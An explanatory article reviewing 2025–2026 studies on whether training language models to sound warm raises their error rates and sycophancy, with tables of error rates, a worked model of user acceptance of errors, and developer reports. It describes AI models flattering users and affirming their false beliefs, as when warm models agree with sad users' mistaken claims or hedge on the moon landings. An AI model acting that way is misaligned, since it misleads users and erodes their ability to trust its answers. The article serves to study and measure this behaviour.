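Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. In relative terms, errors increased by an average of 60%. Tasks on which the original models made few errors inflated this figure.

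The paper's abstract gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, which fits the worst-affected models and conditions better than the average. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), describes this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which reads as a relative change and so understates the average increase.

Some of the errors were evasions. When asked whether the moon landings were real, an original model confirmed that they were, while a warm one said there were many differing opinions. Others were simple mistakes, as when the warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war without American involvement, then added that the US had played a significant role in it.

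### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals, in relative terms, to affirm these false beliefs. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was about seven points higher even when the user didn't, so the extra sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) accounts for roughly four points.

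The averages hide large differences between models. These are the error rates from the preprint, averaged over the four tasks:

| | Plain question, original | Plain question, warm | Sad user with false belief, original | Sad user with false belief, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-70b | 21.5% | 26.3% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| Llama-8b | 29.3% | 29.5% | 33.6% | 48.6% |
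| Qwen-32b | 17.3% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | 32.1% | 25.5% | 39.4% |

Llama-8b hardly got worse on plain questions, but it was wrong almost half the time when sad users stated a false belief. A developer who tested only plain questions would have missed this problem.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Further training can damage a model whatever the training data contain, so the extra errors might not have come from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks to test this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

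In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. In the last check, the researchers instructed models to be warm without retraining them, and the losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. On plain questions, a warm prompt made Qwen-32b about four points less accurate but Llama-70b about four points more accurate.

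The cold models are good evidence that tone matters. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train any model on the unedited replies, so a benefit from the cold style could have hidden some damage from the training itself.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added this control. They trained three smaller models on about 16,000 conversations from the same source, with the replies either unedited or rewritten to be warm. Training on the unedited replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. On the four benchmarks closest to Ibrahim and colleagues' tasks, models trained on warm replies scored higher than those trained on unedited replies in seven of 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the decline is the mismatch between casual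 conversations and test questions, not warmth.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so their models could lose more of their other skills. Their medical and misconception questions were also multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' models answered freely and could reassure or agree with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues' own multiple-choice test also showed little loss of accuracy, except in Llama-8b. Warmth therefore probably caused much of the loss in the first study, but a developer whose model gets worse after warmth training shouldn't assume that warmth is the reason.

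### How many more errors users would accept

Ibrahim and colleagues measured what models wrote, not what users believed or did. To see what a drop in accuracy could mean for users, suppose a neutral model is right 85% of the time and users accept 80% of its wrong answers. A warm version is right 75% of the time, and users accept 85% of its wrong answers. (All four figures are invented.) If r is the model's reliability and f is the share of wrong answers that users accept, then

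accepted errors per 100 questions = 100 · (1 − r) · f

This gives 12 accepted errors for the neutral model and about 21 for the warm one. The table also shows the two cases in which only accuracy or only acceptance changes.

| | Model is right 85% of the time | Model is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept 80% of wrong answers | 12 | 20 |
| Users accept 85% of wrong answers | 12.75 | 21.25 |

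Greater acceptance alone adds 0.75 accepted errors, and lower accuracy alone adds 8. The remaining 0.5 arises because users are also more likely to accept the additional errors. A crossed experiment that kept both versions at 85% accuracy would have found only the 0.75 increase, and researchers might reasonably have concluded that warmth was harmless.

How much each effect contributes depends on the figures assumed. Suppose instead that users accept half of the neutral model's wrong answers and two thirds of the warm model's, roughly the difference that Yazan and colleagues' estimate implies. Suppose also that accuracy falls by 7.4 points, Ibrahim and colleagues' average. The higher acceptance alone then adds 2.5 errors, and the lower accuracy alone adds 3.7. The drop in accuracy matters most when users already accept nearly everything, because warmth can then barely raise acceptance.

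Users could offset the drop in accuracy by becoming warier. To keep accepted errors at 12 in the first example, they would have to accept only 48% of the warm model's wrong answers instead of 80%. Without feedback, they are unlikely to notice that they need to be warier. Warmth training can therefore worsen calibration even if it doesn't change trust. Someone who correctly trusted the neutral model to be right 85% of the time, and trusted the warm model just as much, would overestimate the warm model's accuracy by ten points.

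None of this applies if the company only adds a name, a photograph or a voice and leaves the answers unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to reassure people and validate their feelings, which is much closer to agreeing with them than adding a name is.

### Why warmth and agreement go together

People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to do the same from human writing. They may also learn it from human ratings. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for a 2025 update that made GPT-4o too sycophantic, writing that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated critical replies as the least warm, so training a model to earn high warmth ratings may also train it not to correct people. But excessive validation made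 the AI seem biased and less reliable.

The link also appears inside models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found overlapping patterns of internal activity for warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B, a small, old model. Suppressing the sycophancy pattern cut the model's sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. When the researchers suppressed sycophancy and boosted warmth together, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth was 30. Separating the two patterns mathematically raised warmth to 43 without increasing sycophancy, which recovered some of the lost warmth but not most of it.

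Studies of other models suggest a less consistent connection. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models tended to be more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, but the other four did not. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes experiments on three models in which researchers could change how much flattering praise a model gave without changing how often it agreed with false claims.

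### Whether a model can be warm and accurate

Shi and colleagues added warmth with little loss of factual accuracy. They trained the same three models on about 4,800 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm answers. Scores on trivia, misconceptions and medical questions stayed within three points of the original models' scores. But scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. All three models did better on that test when they were trained to be warm only with users who needed emotional support, and direct, firm or professional otherwise. The test had only 125 questions, though, and the smallest of the three differences could be due to chance. This is some evidence that selective warmth is safer than constant warmth.

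Newer models can also be less sycophantic without turning cold if they are given the right instructions. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement or praise. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of these conversations. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its rate from 64% to 7%, but in separate conversations that tested how it treated users' feelings, its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth lowered Gemini's sycophancy to 25% with almost no coldness, and cut sycophancy by about half or more in the three other models tested with it. This prompt still allowed more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt, and it may work less well elsewhere because Pulipaka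 and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules.

Developers also report mixed results. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. Anthropic tested whether its Claude models would change course when continuing older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back, changed course 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and noted that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. In a different test, both models were far less sycophantic than an earlier Claude model.

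Anthropic later trained Opus 4.7 on invented conversations in which users seeking relationship advice pushed back against the model. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in such conversations and also improved on other topics. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so the new training data may not be the reason for the improvement.
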